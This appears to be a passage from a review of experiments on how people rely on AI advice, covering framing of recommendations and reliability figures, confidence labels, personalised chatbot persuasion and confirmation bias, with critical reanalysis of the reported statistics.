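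Their experiment used word puzzles instead of the files. The 290 UK participants saw sets of 16 words, some chosen to suggest a false theme, and judged whether a given theme was present. They completed ten trials with feedback and ten without. A control group had no AI. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation. One got it alone, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation, a design that Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven. The researchers prepared the assistance in advance from GPT-4 outputs and calibrated it to be right 70% of the time.

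Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, and neither did d′, which rose in every group between the first ten trials and the last ten. The evidence threshold did differ. The baseline value of c was 1.16, and the groups departed from the control group as follows:

| Assistance | Difference in c from the control group |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty | −0.34 |
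| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three groups with recommendations required less evidence before they said that a theme was present. In two of these groups, the threshold also fell between the two halves of the experiment, while it stayed stable in the control and hypothesis-driven groups. But participants in the hypothesis-driven group took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a recommendation alone.

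Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it is unclear whether it made decisions worse. A threshold of 1.16 is very strict. If we assume for illustration that d′ was 1, participants at that threshold would detect the theme in only about 25% of the puzzles that contained it and wrongly report it in about 5% of those that did not. Lowering c by 0.34 would raise these rates to about 37% and 9%. If half of the puzzles contained the theme, participants would make slightly fewer errors in total. The shift could still make the forensic analyst's decisions worse, because false accusations do so much harm.

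Such a shift can also have more than one cause. Participants with the strict threshold in this example would say "present" in about 15% of cases. If the system answered "present" in half of all cases and they adopted its answer every third time, they would say "present" in about 27%. Their measured threshold would fall even though they read the words exactly as before. A lower c could therefore mean that people accept weaker evidence, or that they occasionally copy a system that answers "present" more often than they do. The two call for different remedies, because showing the operator more evidence might help with the first, while the second depends on how often the system answers "present".

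Participants who knew more about this kind of task had a higher d′ but a similar threshold (c), so Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. However, these experts were members of the public who knew more about word puzzles, and none had professional experience of deciding how much evidence is enough. A similar c is also only indirect evidence that the threshold shifted by a similar amount. The result does agree with the crisis-call experiment, where clinicians followed biased recommendations much as non-experts did.

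### The same figure in positive and negative terms

A cleaner test of framing than these comparisons describes the same prediction in opposite ways. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, did this with 750 people from the United States and the United Kingdom who acted as recruiters in a simulated hiring task. They decided which business-school graduates to invite for an interview, five in a practice round and ten in the test. For each candidate, they saw grades, work experience and a prediction from a statistical model that was right 83% of the time. One group saw the prediction as a chance of success (for instance "80% probability of success"), another as a chance of failure ("20% probability of failure"), and a third saw both figures.

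The frame had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with the model. Compared with the group that saw both figures, agreement was 1.2 percentage points higher with the success frame and 1.0 point lower with the failure frame. About half of the participants failed at least one of two attention checks, which could have hidden an effect, but those who passed both also showed no significant difference. The test statistics for the full sample imply that an average difference of much more than four points in either direction is unlikely.

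Sánchez Olszewski's experiment is good evidence that the frame did not change how often participants agreed with the model, but it leaves open whether the frame changed how many candidates they invited. Participants counted as agreeing when they invited a candidate with at least a 50% chance of success or turned down one with less. Suppose that the model favours five of ten candidates. With the success frame, a recruiter invites four of those five and two of the others, so she agrees with the model seven times. With the failure frame, she is warier and invites three of the five and one of the others. She still agrees seven times, but invites four people instead of six. A frame that made recruiters more or less willing to invite every candidate could therefore leave the agreement rate unchanged.

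The null result may also be genuine. Sánchez Olszewski notes that studies with strong framing effects often give participants little besides the framed figure, as with the basketball players described only by their shooting percentage, whereas these recruiters saw a whole profile. Each recruiter also saw the same frame for every candidate, so the wording could not suggest that one candidate was unusual. Two earlier experiments with decision aids, both cited by Sánchez Olszewski, also found no consistent framing effect. In one, telling participants that they might gain or lose an important client did not change how much they relied on a computer's recommendation. In the other, the framing of an automated report changed the intention to investigate possible fraud in a Mexican sample but not in an American one.

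Older research on actuarial risk scores found that wording did affect the decision itself. Actuarial instruments, which predate modern machine learning, place a person in a risk category and show how many past members of that category went on to offend. Reading such a report is much the same task as using a decision-support system. Scurich and John's *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* (2011) examined decisions about whether to confine someone to a psychiatric institution against their will. According to Ruback and colleagues' summary, describing a person as 26% likely to be violent led to more decisions to commit than describing the person as 74% likely to be nonviolent.

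The two figures are logically equivalent, and Ruback and colleagues attribute the difference to people's strong aversion to losses. Readers may also have taken the choice to report the chance of violence as a sign that 26% was high, but that inference would be unjustified if a program used the same wording for every case.

The commitment and hiring results are compatible, because a frame that makes people more willing to confine everyone raises the number of commitments but may not change the agreement rate. The settings also differ, since the prediction of violence concerned harm to other people and the hiring prediction concerned a candidate's prospects. The commitment result is limited evidence about AI systems because it comes from a statistical score in a legal setting, but it shows that restating a percentage as its complement can change a serious decision.

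### Percentages and frequencies

A designer who has chosen to report the chance of violence must still decide whether to write it as a frequency or a percentage. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, found that describing a patient's dangerousness as "2 out of 10" led to much higher perceived risk than describing it as "20%". *Communicating Violence Risk*, a 2002 follow-up by Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, reports that clinicians in the earlier research were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after "20% likely".

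Slovic and colleagues explained this by the mental images that the formats call up. "Two out of ten" makes a reader picture two violent people, while "20%" is abstract. If these images cause the effect, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. The follow-up tested this with 226 clinical psychologists, and Ruback and colleagues report that vivid descriptions did make those who worked in forensic settings more cautious. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a vivid description can also make the violence seem more serious, which changing a percentage to a frequency should not do.

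The formats may also differ in content. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, warns against statements such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they do not say whom the figure describes. The wording "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" names the group. Similarly, "20 out of 100 patients" makes clear that the figure comes from a group of patients, while "20% likely" does not. Part of the apparent effect of frequencies could therefore come from naming the group.

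The effect did not reappear in a later experiment that named the group in both versions. Misuraca, Faraci and Scaffidi Abbate (2022), in *Maximizers' Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format*, told 114 Italian students that of every 100 patients similar to a Mr Rossi, either "10" or "10%" would probably commit a violent act. The students rated his risk from 1 to 7. Their average was 2.66 with the frequency and 3.26 with the percentage, the reverse of the earlier finding. The paper reports this difference as significant, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The percentage version was also awkwardly worded, since "of every 100 patients, 10%" mixes the two formats. The study is too small and too different from the original to overturn it, but designers still have little evidence that frequencies always sound more alarming.

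The response format also affects the answers people give. *Violence risk assessment and risk communication* reports a postal survey with 409 respondents in which clinicians judged patients less likely to harm someone when the response scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities. The case summaries did not account for this difference, since only the scale had changed. When a decision-support system asks the operator to enter an estimate before or after the advice, the choice of scale can shift that estimate before the advice has any influence.

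### Arguments written for one reader

Fixed sentences and percentages limit how a designer can word a recommendation. A language model can write a different argument for every user while recommending the same thing. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested this with 240 people in the United States who had invested in the stock market. They chose three pharmaceutical companies for which several rankings were defensible. Participants ranked the companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot running on GPT-5.4, and then ranked them again.

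The chatbot argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers assigned in rotation regardless of the participant's own ranking. For half of the participants, it tailored the argument to their profile. Each tailored reply had to connect a point about a company with a fact about the person, such as their occupation, age, income or household, and the person's values determined which considerations came first. Separately, the chatbot matched its style to the personality of half of the participants, for instance by using exclamation marks with extraverts. Transcript checks found that the chatbot always advocated its assigned ranking and covered the evidence equally well with and without each kind of personalisation.

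Framing the argument to the user's profile raised the share of participants who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also moved rankings further towards the chatbot's. Rahman and colleagues added up how many places each company was from its position in the chatbot's ranking, and compared the totals before and after the conversation. A participant who switched from B, A, C to the chatbot's A, B, C would have moved 2 places closer, out of a maximum of 4. The average movement was 0.98 places without the framing and 1.48 with it, and the framing doubled the odds of a larger movement (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38).

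Matching the style had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking when the style matched (53.3% against 40.8%), but the difference was no longer significant once Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Fitting the framing to the profile also left several measures unchanged. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company before and after the conversation, and these ratings moved towards the chatbot's preference by 27.4 points without the fitted framing and 27.6 with it, on a measure that could range from −200 to 200. Changes in confidence did not differ significantly either. The framing therefore affected only how people ranked the companies, where a small change of opinion can swap two close options.

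In the group that had neither kind of personalisation, the conversation with the chatbot alone persuaded 26.7% of participants to change their ranking. The framing added to that effect.

Participants who received the framed arguments said the chatbot had influenced them more than other participants did (an average of 5.20 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but they did not rate it as significantly more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. A company that monitored only its users' satisfaction or trust would have missed the change in their choices.

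No ranking was correct, so changing a ranking was not in itself an error. An argument about a person's income could even help her see what she wants from an investment. But the chatbot would have used the same income, job and values to argue for any of the six rankings, so the argument's fit with her life was no evidence that the recommended ranking suited her better than another. Participants learned only afterwards that the ranking had been assigned in advance, and many may have taken the fit as a sign that the chatbot had worked out what was best for them.

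Reasons that don't refer to the user may have less effect. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus based on the portfolio's simulated performance. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice. Half saw only the recommended percentages, while the others also read a short paragraph about how the portfolio balanced return and stability.

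Choi and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to people's final portfolios. They scored each portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1. The two groups would have ended 1 point apart if everyone had copied the advice, and 0 points apart if everyone had ignored it. They ended 0.37 apart on average. The aggressive recommendation allocated 40 percentage points more of the balance to high-risk products than the conservative one did, and participants who received it allocated about 14 percentage points more than those who received the conservative one.

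The written rationale did not significantly change this. The figure was 0.324 without the rationale and 0.412 with it, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.179). The rationale also did not make people's portfolios more aggressive or more conservative overall. It may still have had an effect, because the standard errors are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 0.2, which would be more than half the effect of the percentages alone.

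The two investment experiments are too different to show that people respond to reasons about themselves and ignore general ones. The pension participants read one fixed paragraph beside a table of numbers, while the stock investors talked for up to ten minutes with a chatbot that answered their questions and defended its ranking. An experiment that showed everyone the same portfolio, but gave some people a personal paragraph and others a general one, could separate the effect of the personal content from that of the conversation.

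## How descriptions of the system's reliability change reliance

Operators often learn about a system before it gives them advice. A manual or training session may describe it as "right 75% of the time" or, equivalently, "wrong 25% of the time". This is attribute framing of the adviser instead of the advice, and it could affect every decision the operator later makes with the system.

Suppose a physician is right about pneumonia 70% of the time and the system is right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the system is more likely to be right when they disagree, because it is slightly more accurate. Now suppose she believes the system is 80% accurate when told it is "right 75% of the time", but 65% accurate when told it is "wrong 25% of the time". After a disagreement, she would put her own chance of being right at 37% in the first case and accept the system's answer, but at 56%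 in the second and keep her diagnosis. The wording could also prompt her to look at the X-ray again before accepting the output, without changing her estimate of the system's accuracy.

A physician may rely less on a system when its developer states its error rate instead of its accuracy. This is less clearly a mistake than reacting to the fixed wording of a patient's report. The description concerns the system as a whole, so a developer who volunteers the error rate may be revealing that it is high for a product of this kind. But how the system compares with its competitors has little bearing on whether the physician should follow it. She needs to know its accuracy and her own to decide that, and either wording gives her the system's accuracy.

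### Accuracy rates and error rates

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, summarise conflicting results from earlier research. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that people looking for a letter among other letters used a diagnostic aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song found no difference between an "80% accuracy" and a "20% error rate" in a survival exercise, but giving either figure made people trust the AI less than giving no figure did.

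Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested framing in a driving simulator. Thirty participants each completed 16 drives along a foggy road in an automated car. They played a word game until the car neared an intersection, where the system reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight. Participants had seven seconds to choose. The system's suggestions were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, with ten participants at each level. Before every drive, participants read a positive or a negative description of the system. At the 75% level, for example, they read that it had "a relatively high chance" of success or "a relatively low chance" of failure.

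Actual reliability strongly affected both reliance and trust. Participants followed 100%, 76% and 52% of the suggestions at the three reliability levels, and their average trust fell from 4.05 to 3.40 and 3.09 on a five-point scale. Framing had no significant effect on any measure. Trust was slightly higher after the negative description than after the positive one (3.56 against 3.47, p = 0.092), contrary to what one would expect. The paper's conclusion still lists positive framing as one reason drivers relied on the system and watched the road less, but its results do not support this.

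The study could hardly have found an effect on compliance. Participants could see the intersection and chose correctly in 98% of drives, so they followed the system almost exactly as often as it was right. A description can't change much when the operator can easily check the answer. The trust ratings could have shifted more, but the sample was small. With 30 people who each see both wordings, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift only if the shift is at least about half the standard deviation of the individual shifts. An effect confined to one reliability level, with ten people, would have to be about twice that size. Li and colleagues also analysed the 480 drives as if each came from a different person.

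The descriptions were vague. Participants never saw a percentage, and were told that the system that was right half the time had "a low chance" of success. Some participants noticed no difference between the positive and negative wordings, and one said he had grown numb to them by the last few drives. The experiment makes a large effect on trust unlikely in this setting, but it provides little evidence about a smaller effect, or about percentages that an operator reads once and remembers.

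Vicente and Matute used percentages and a task in which the system's errors were harder to spot. In their first experiment, 175 university students played clinicians detecting a fictitious disease from tissue images. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third group received no figure. The AI then labelled 60 images. It was wrong on all ten images with 40% dark cells and right on the other 50, so its true error rate was 16.7%. Finally, participants classified 25 images without the AI.

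On the ten images with wrong advice, participants made errors 13% of the time after reading "20% wrong", 20% after reading "80% correct" and 29% without a figure. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than stressing accuracy did. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the two wordings was far from significant (p = 0.997 in the second half of the assisted phase). The only significant difference between groups in any block of trials was between "20% wrong" and no figure, in that same half. The gap of 7 percentage points between the wordings has a margin of error of roughly 11 or 12 points either way, based on the published standard deviations. As in the crisis-call experiment, the results do not establish a difference between the two wordings. They are better evidence that disclosing the error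 rate helps than that an error rate works better than an accuracy rate.

It also gives some reason to doubt that the wording worked by changing what people believed about the system. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, the "20% wrong" group estimated 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%. If the accuracy figure had made the system seem better, the second estimate should have been lower. However, the second group's answers varied widely, and a few people may have entered the percentage of correct recommendations by mistake. The group without a figure came closest to the truth, at 22%, yet followed the wrong advice most often, so knowing roughly how often the system erred evidently did not make people check the cases where it was wrong.

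People's beliefs about a system's accuracy can also change without a change in how much they rely on it. In the study of faces by Kovach and colleagues, seeing the AI's accuracy figures barely affected how participants revised their answers, but it brought their later estimates of its accuracy closer to the truth. When the AI answered "Over 21", it was right 73.3% of the time. Participants who had received the figures estimated 70.9% on average, and the others estimated 65.1%.

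### General warnings

A warning without any numbers may be easier to remember. In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute told 198 people recruited online that AI systems can help to reduce human error. Half of them also read that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. A third experiment with 243 people repeated this and added a group who read the warning but worked without AI throughout. The AI was now wrong on the ten images with 60% dark cells. All three experiments measured errors on the kind of image that the AI got wrong, first with its advice and then after the researchers had switched it off:

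| Experiment | Message | Errors with AI advice | Errors afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | Warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, never any AI | 4% (no advice) | 6% |

The warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, which used almost the same procedure, it made no significant difference while the AI was on. A rough pooling of the two results suggests that the warning reduced errors by about 8 percentage points, but the true reduction could be close to zero or twice as large.

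On the images the AI got wrong, participants in the third experiment were wrong 32% of the time even with the warning, against 4% for people who had never had the AI. But the AI prevented some errors on the mirror-image samples, with 40% dark cells, where people without it were wrong 13% of the time and people with it 3% to 5%. Over all 60 images, participants made about 3.8 errors with the AI and a warning, 3.9 with the AI and no warning, and 1.9 without the AI. They did better without it because they could do this task almost perfectly on their own. A clinician who finds the task hard might gain more from the AI's correct answers than she loses to its wrong ones.

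For the same reason, the experiments cannot show whether a warning has downsides. Vicente and Matute found no sign in the first experiment that the error figure made people reject correct advice, but participants rarely needed that advice. A warning that makes people more sceptical in general could do harm in a harder task.

The last column of the table shows that people kept making the AI's error after the AI was removed. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning still made significantly more of these errors than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not differ significantly from either. This is consistent with the warning giving some protection, but again does not show that it caused the difference. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) adds supporting evidence from a more realistic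 task, and reports that presenting computer-aided detection as fallible helped people searching mammograms for cancer.

### "Extensively tested" or "still undergoing testing"

A description can also include how much an adviser has been tested and whether it is a person or a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) varied both in a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

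Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and parts of the image were obscured. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was "still undergoing testing". The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other one.

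| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice (share of the same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

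Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched public. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI had no significant effect on either group. The paper's summary statistics put the overall rates of changing at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the rates in its text. The discrepancy is unexplained, but the ratio between the groups is similar in both sets of figures.

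In the full sample of 9,000, where small differences are easier to detect, the testing label did have a significant effect, but it raised the rate of changing answers by less than two percentage points. Its effect also depended on whether the adviser was labeled human or AI. People changed their answers most often for an extensively tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more than the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a human novice. The testing label mattered more to people with above-average trust in AI, while those with less trust seemed to rely on their general opinion of the technology.

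The cadets' reaction to the testing label is not strictly a framing effect, because "extensively tested" and "still undergoing testing" describe different facts. If the labels are true, the adviser that has completed its testing is probably better, so ignoring the label would be a mistake. This inference isn't certain, because testing can also show that a system is mediocre, and the label did not include test results. In this experiment, the label did not predict accuracy, so relying on it didn't help the cadets, but they had no reason to expect that. Their reaction fits what Kahn and colleagues call justified confidence.

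The cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often. The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Only participants who started with the right answer could switch to a wrong one. If participants were initially right as often as they were during practice, cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers after wrong advice and the public about 35%.

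Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the cadets' education, which includes training in warfighting and in the use of AI. But the difference could also come from skill at the task. With two possible answers, the public's practice accuracy of 52% is close to guessing, so they had good reason to follow almost any adviser, while cadets, who were right 77% of the time, needed a much better one. The public's higher rate of following wrong advice is therefore not, by itself, evidence of automation bias. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, suggests that operators more often underuse diagnostic aids than rely on them too much, and that they use the aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

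The difference between cadets and the public remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds measure skill poorly. If everyone had guessed, scores would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the public's was 25. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the difference in ability. The 2022 survey also suggests that skill can explain the cadets' sensitivity to the testing label. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time for an extensively tested AI and 16% for one still in testing, while those with low scores changed theirs at about the same rate for both.

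The three-year gap between the samples is another possible explanation. AI chatbots came into everyday use in the meantime, and the cadets scored higher on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25). Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but they accept that some of the cadets' higher scores reflect greater exposure to AI since 2022. In the earlier survey, reliance varied with AI background. The predicted probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. The groups also differed in nationality and gender (57% of the public sample were women, against 28% of the cadets). Comparing the cadets with American civilian students surveyed in 2025 who had the same practice scores would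 better test the effect of military education.

The similar rates of "rejecting" correct advice, about 45% in both groups, are weak evidence of how much the cadets trusted the AI. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, so 45% of all rounds is about 90% of those with correct advice. Most of the cadets must already have been right in those rounds, and the study counted them as rejecting the advice because they did not change their answer. Kahn and colleagues concede that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, so it can't support their conclusion that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias.

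### Confidence in a single answer

An operator can't tell from an overall error rate which answers to doubt. Vicente and Matute's first AI was right 83% of the time but wrong on every image with 40% dark cells, and no one could have learned this from the overall figure, however it was worded. A confidence score describes the reliability of one answer. The scores are calibrated if they match the system's record, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

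In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI answered 10 of the 20 puzzles correctly, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26%. On eight puzzles, the label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, which the researchers called calibrated. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five the label was medium.

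Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with calibrated labels and by only 2 points after advice with miscalibrated ones. Fregosi and colleagues also compared how often people made good and bad use of the advice, as ratios of odds. A value above 1 means that the error was more common than the correct response:

| AI's stated confidence | Wrong advice: giving up a right answer rather than keeping it | Right advice: keeping a wrong answer rather than correcting it |
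|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

A high-confidence label on the AI's advice made people more likely to give up a right answer, although most still kept it. A low-confidence label had a larger effect, because people then usually ignored advice that would have corrected their mistake. The low-confidence label was especially harmful here because the AI was right about twice as often as people working alone.

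Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were miscalibrated, and point out that participants rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful. The design can't show this, because wrong advice counted as miscalibrated whenever it came with high confidence. For wrong advice, the effect of miscalibration therefore can't be separated from the effect of a high-confidence label. A simpler explanation is that people followed the labels, which helped when the labels were accurate and hurt when they weren't. Every participant also solved the same puzzles in the same order, and there were few puzzles of each type, so differences in difficulty could have affected the results.

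People who had no information about the labels' quality could reasonably follow them. But across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label correctly indicated whether the system's answer was right only eight times, little better than a coin toss. An operator cannot discover this from a single case. She would need to know how often the system's highly confident answers had been right in the past, the same kind of record that an overall accuracy rate summarises.

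Numerical scores may help people notice an AI's errors, but the evidence is weak. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of AI support on visual reasoning puzzles. People who saw the AI's predicted probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its wrong predictions, the highest rate of any group, but the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, but no addition, including the probabilities, was significantly better than showing the prediction alone.

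Calibrated confidence scores do not necessarily produce the best decisions, because people may give them too little weight. Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that people sometimes became more accurate when an AI overstated its confidence. Overstating confidence can offset an operator's reluctance to follow good advice, but it also makes wrong advice more persuasive. Any benefit therefore depends on how often the system is right when the operator is wrong.

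## Advice that agrees or disagrees with the operator's own judgement

An operator can compare a system's answer with her own even when the system gives no sign of how reliable its answer is. Researchers usually study the effect of this comparison by having participants judge a case alone, see advice that matches or contradicts their judgement, and then judge the case again. Using a simulated system lets researchers randomly assign participants to receive advice that agrees or disagrees with them.

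Most of these experiments measure only whether people react differently to advice that agrees with their own judgement than to advice that disagrees with it. A reasonable person would also react differently, so a difference alone does not show confirmation bias.

### Trust in advice that agrees

*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports a study of mental health professionals and psychology students. Participants made a preliminary diagnosis from a description of a patient and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that departed from their own judgement. Bashkirova and Krpan conclude that practitioners show confirmation bias rather than unconditional trust in AI.

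Trusting a recommendation more because it matches one's own judgement is not in itself an error. In the pneumonia example with independent errors, the system is right in 90% of the cases where it agrees with the physician and in 63% of those where it doesn't. Experts' scepticism can be justified in the same way. If the physician were right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the system would be right in only 31% of their disagreements. People may overrate their own expertise, but we cannot tell this from trust ratings because nobody knows how many points the ratings should differ by.

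Police officers showed a similar difference in trust. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 Dutch officers to respond to a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two locations. The officers then chose which location to go to so they could help close off the area. The researchers had identified the location officers would expect to be right by interviewing police officers beforehand, not by having participants record a choice before seeing the advice. In the robbery, it was the one near the highway, because cash machine robbers almost always escape in fast cars.

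Across 294 completed scenarios, officers rated a recommendation 0.38 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale (interval 0.13 to 0.62), or about a third of a standard deviation, when it named the expected location. They were also more likely to follow recommendations they trusted, but the link was weak. Each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, so a 0.38-point difference corresponds to only about 10% higher odds. Part of this link may also be reverse causation, since an officer who already meant to go to a location had a reason to rate the recommendation highly.

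The published analysis left out a group of officers who received no advice, but Selten (2021) had included them in a master's thesis on the same experiment. Compared with this group, officers who were advised to go to the expected location were significantly more likely to choose it when the three scenarios were combined. Advising officers to go to the other location had no significant effect. Selten took this as evidence of confirmation bias.

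But the expected recommendation could change the decisions only of officers who would otherwise have gone to the other location. It contradicted those officers' own judgement, so the result is better evidence that some officers followed contrary advice than that officers favoured advice that agreed with them.

The results of the individual scenarios also fit poorly with a simple preference for agreement. In the stabbing scenario, only 8% of officers without advice chose the unexpected location, and an unexplained recommendation to go there made this choice significantly more common. In the burglary scenario, officers without advice split evenly between the two locations, so they had no shared expectation for the advice to confirm. The advice had no significant effect on officers' certainty in any scenario, but with about 24 officers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate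 effect.

A small experiment with ChatGPT adds little evidence. In *Exploring the Effects of User Trust in Generative AI on Decision-Making*, Kamada, Takahashi and colleagues had 12 students decide on ten loan applications alone and then again after consulting ChatGPT. The students were right 54.2% of the time alone and 53.3% afterwards, while ChatGPT was right only 49.2% of the time. Given ChatGPT's poor accuracy, any trust based on its agreement would have been misplaced. Kamada and colleagues report that using the chatbot often triggered confirmation bias, but the correlation between agreement and trust across the ten questions was not significant (p = 0.17).

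### Errors that the system confirms

Agreement does the most harm in cases of false confirmation, when the physician and the AI are both wrong. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguishes these cases from two errors that can follow a disagreement. In a true conflict error, a physician who is wrong ignores correct advice. In a false conflict error, a physician abandons a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice.

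Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, for a total of 330 diagnoses. They diagnosed each case alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could revise their diagnosis each time. They also described their reasoning aloud. Rosenbacke set the AI to be right 60% of the time.

About two-thirds of all errors were false confirmations. The physicians tried to work out why when the AI disagreed with them, but when it agreed with a wrong diagnosis, almost none of them changed the diagnosis or looked for more information. They also paid little attention to the explanation on the screen, whether or not its reasons matched their own, even though it could have revealed that the AI had reached the same answer for a bad reason.

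The two-thirds figure is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. In the pneumonia example with overlapping errors, the physician and the system are both wrong in 15% of cases, only the system is wrong in 5%, and only the physician is wrong in 15%. Working alone, she makes 30 errors in 100 cases. If she makes the best use of the advice, by adopting the system's answer whenever they disagree, she makes 20. Of these, 15, or three-quarters, are false confirmations. This share rises as she handles disagreements better.

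In a false confirmation, the physician had already made the error before she saw the advice, so the advice makes things worse only if she would otherwise have kept looking and found her mistake. Rosenbacke's experiment can't show how often this happened, because it had no comparison group that continued without advice and the physicians had only a list of risk factors to go on. Rosenbacke acknowledges that proving confirmation bias would require an experiment designed for that purpose.

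False confirmation still matters for how hospitals use AI. The ethicists Kempt and Nagel propose letting an AI system give the second opinion on a diagnosis unless its opinion differs significantly from the first physician's. No one would then recheck the cases where the physician and the system agree, and Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues object in *AI and XAI Second Opinion* that most errors may be among them.

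In the example above, the physician and the system agree in 80 of 100 cases, and 15 of those diagnoses are wrong. They disagree in the other 20, and 5 of those diagnoses are wrong if she adopts the system's answer. A second physician would therefore find an error in 25% of the disagreements and about 19% of the agreements. When time is short, it is better to check the disagreements first, but checking only those would miss 15 of the 20 errors.

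### Pathologists and a constant weight on advice

A yes-or-no answer either matches the advice or doesn't, but many medical judgements are estimates, which can be closer to the advice or further from it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines one such estimate, the percentage of cells in a tissue image that are tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

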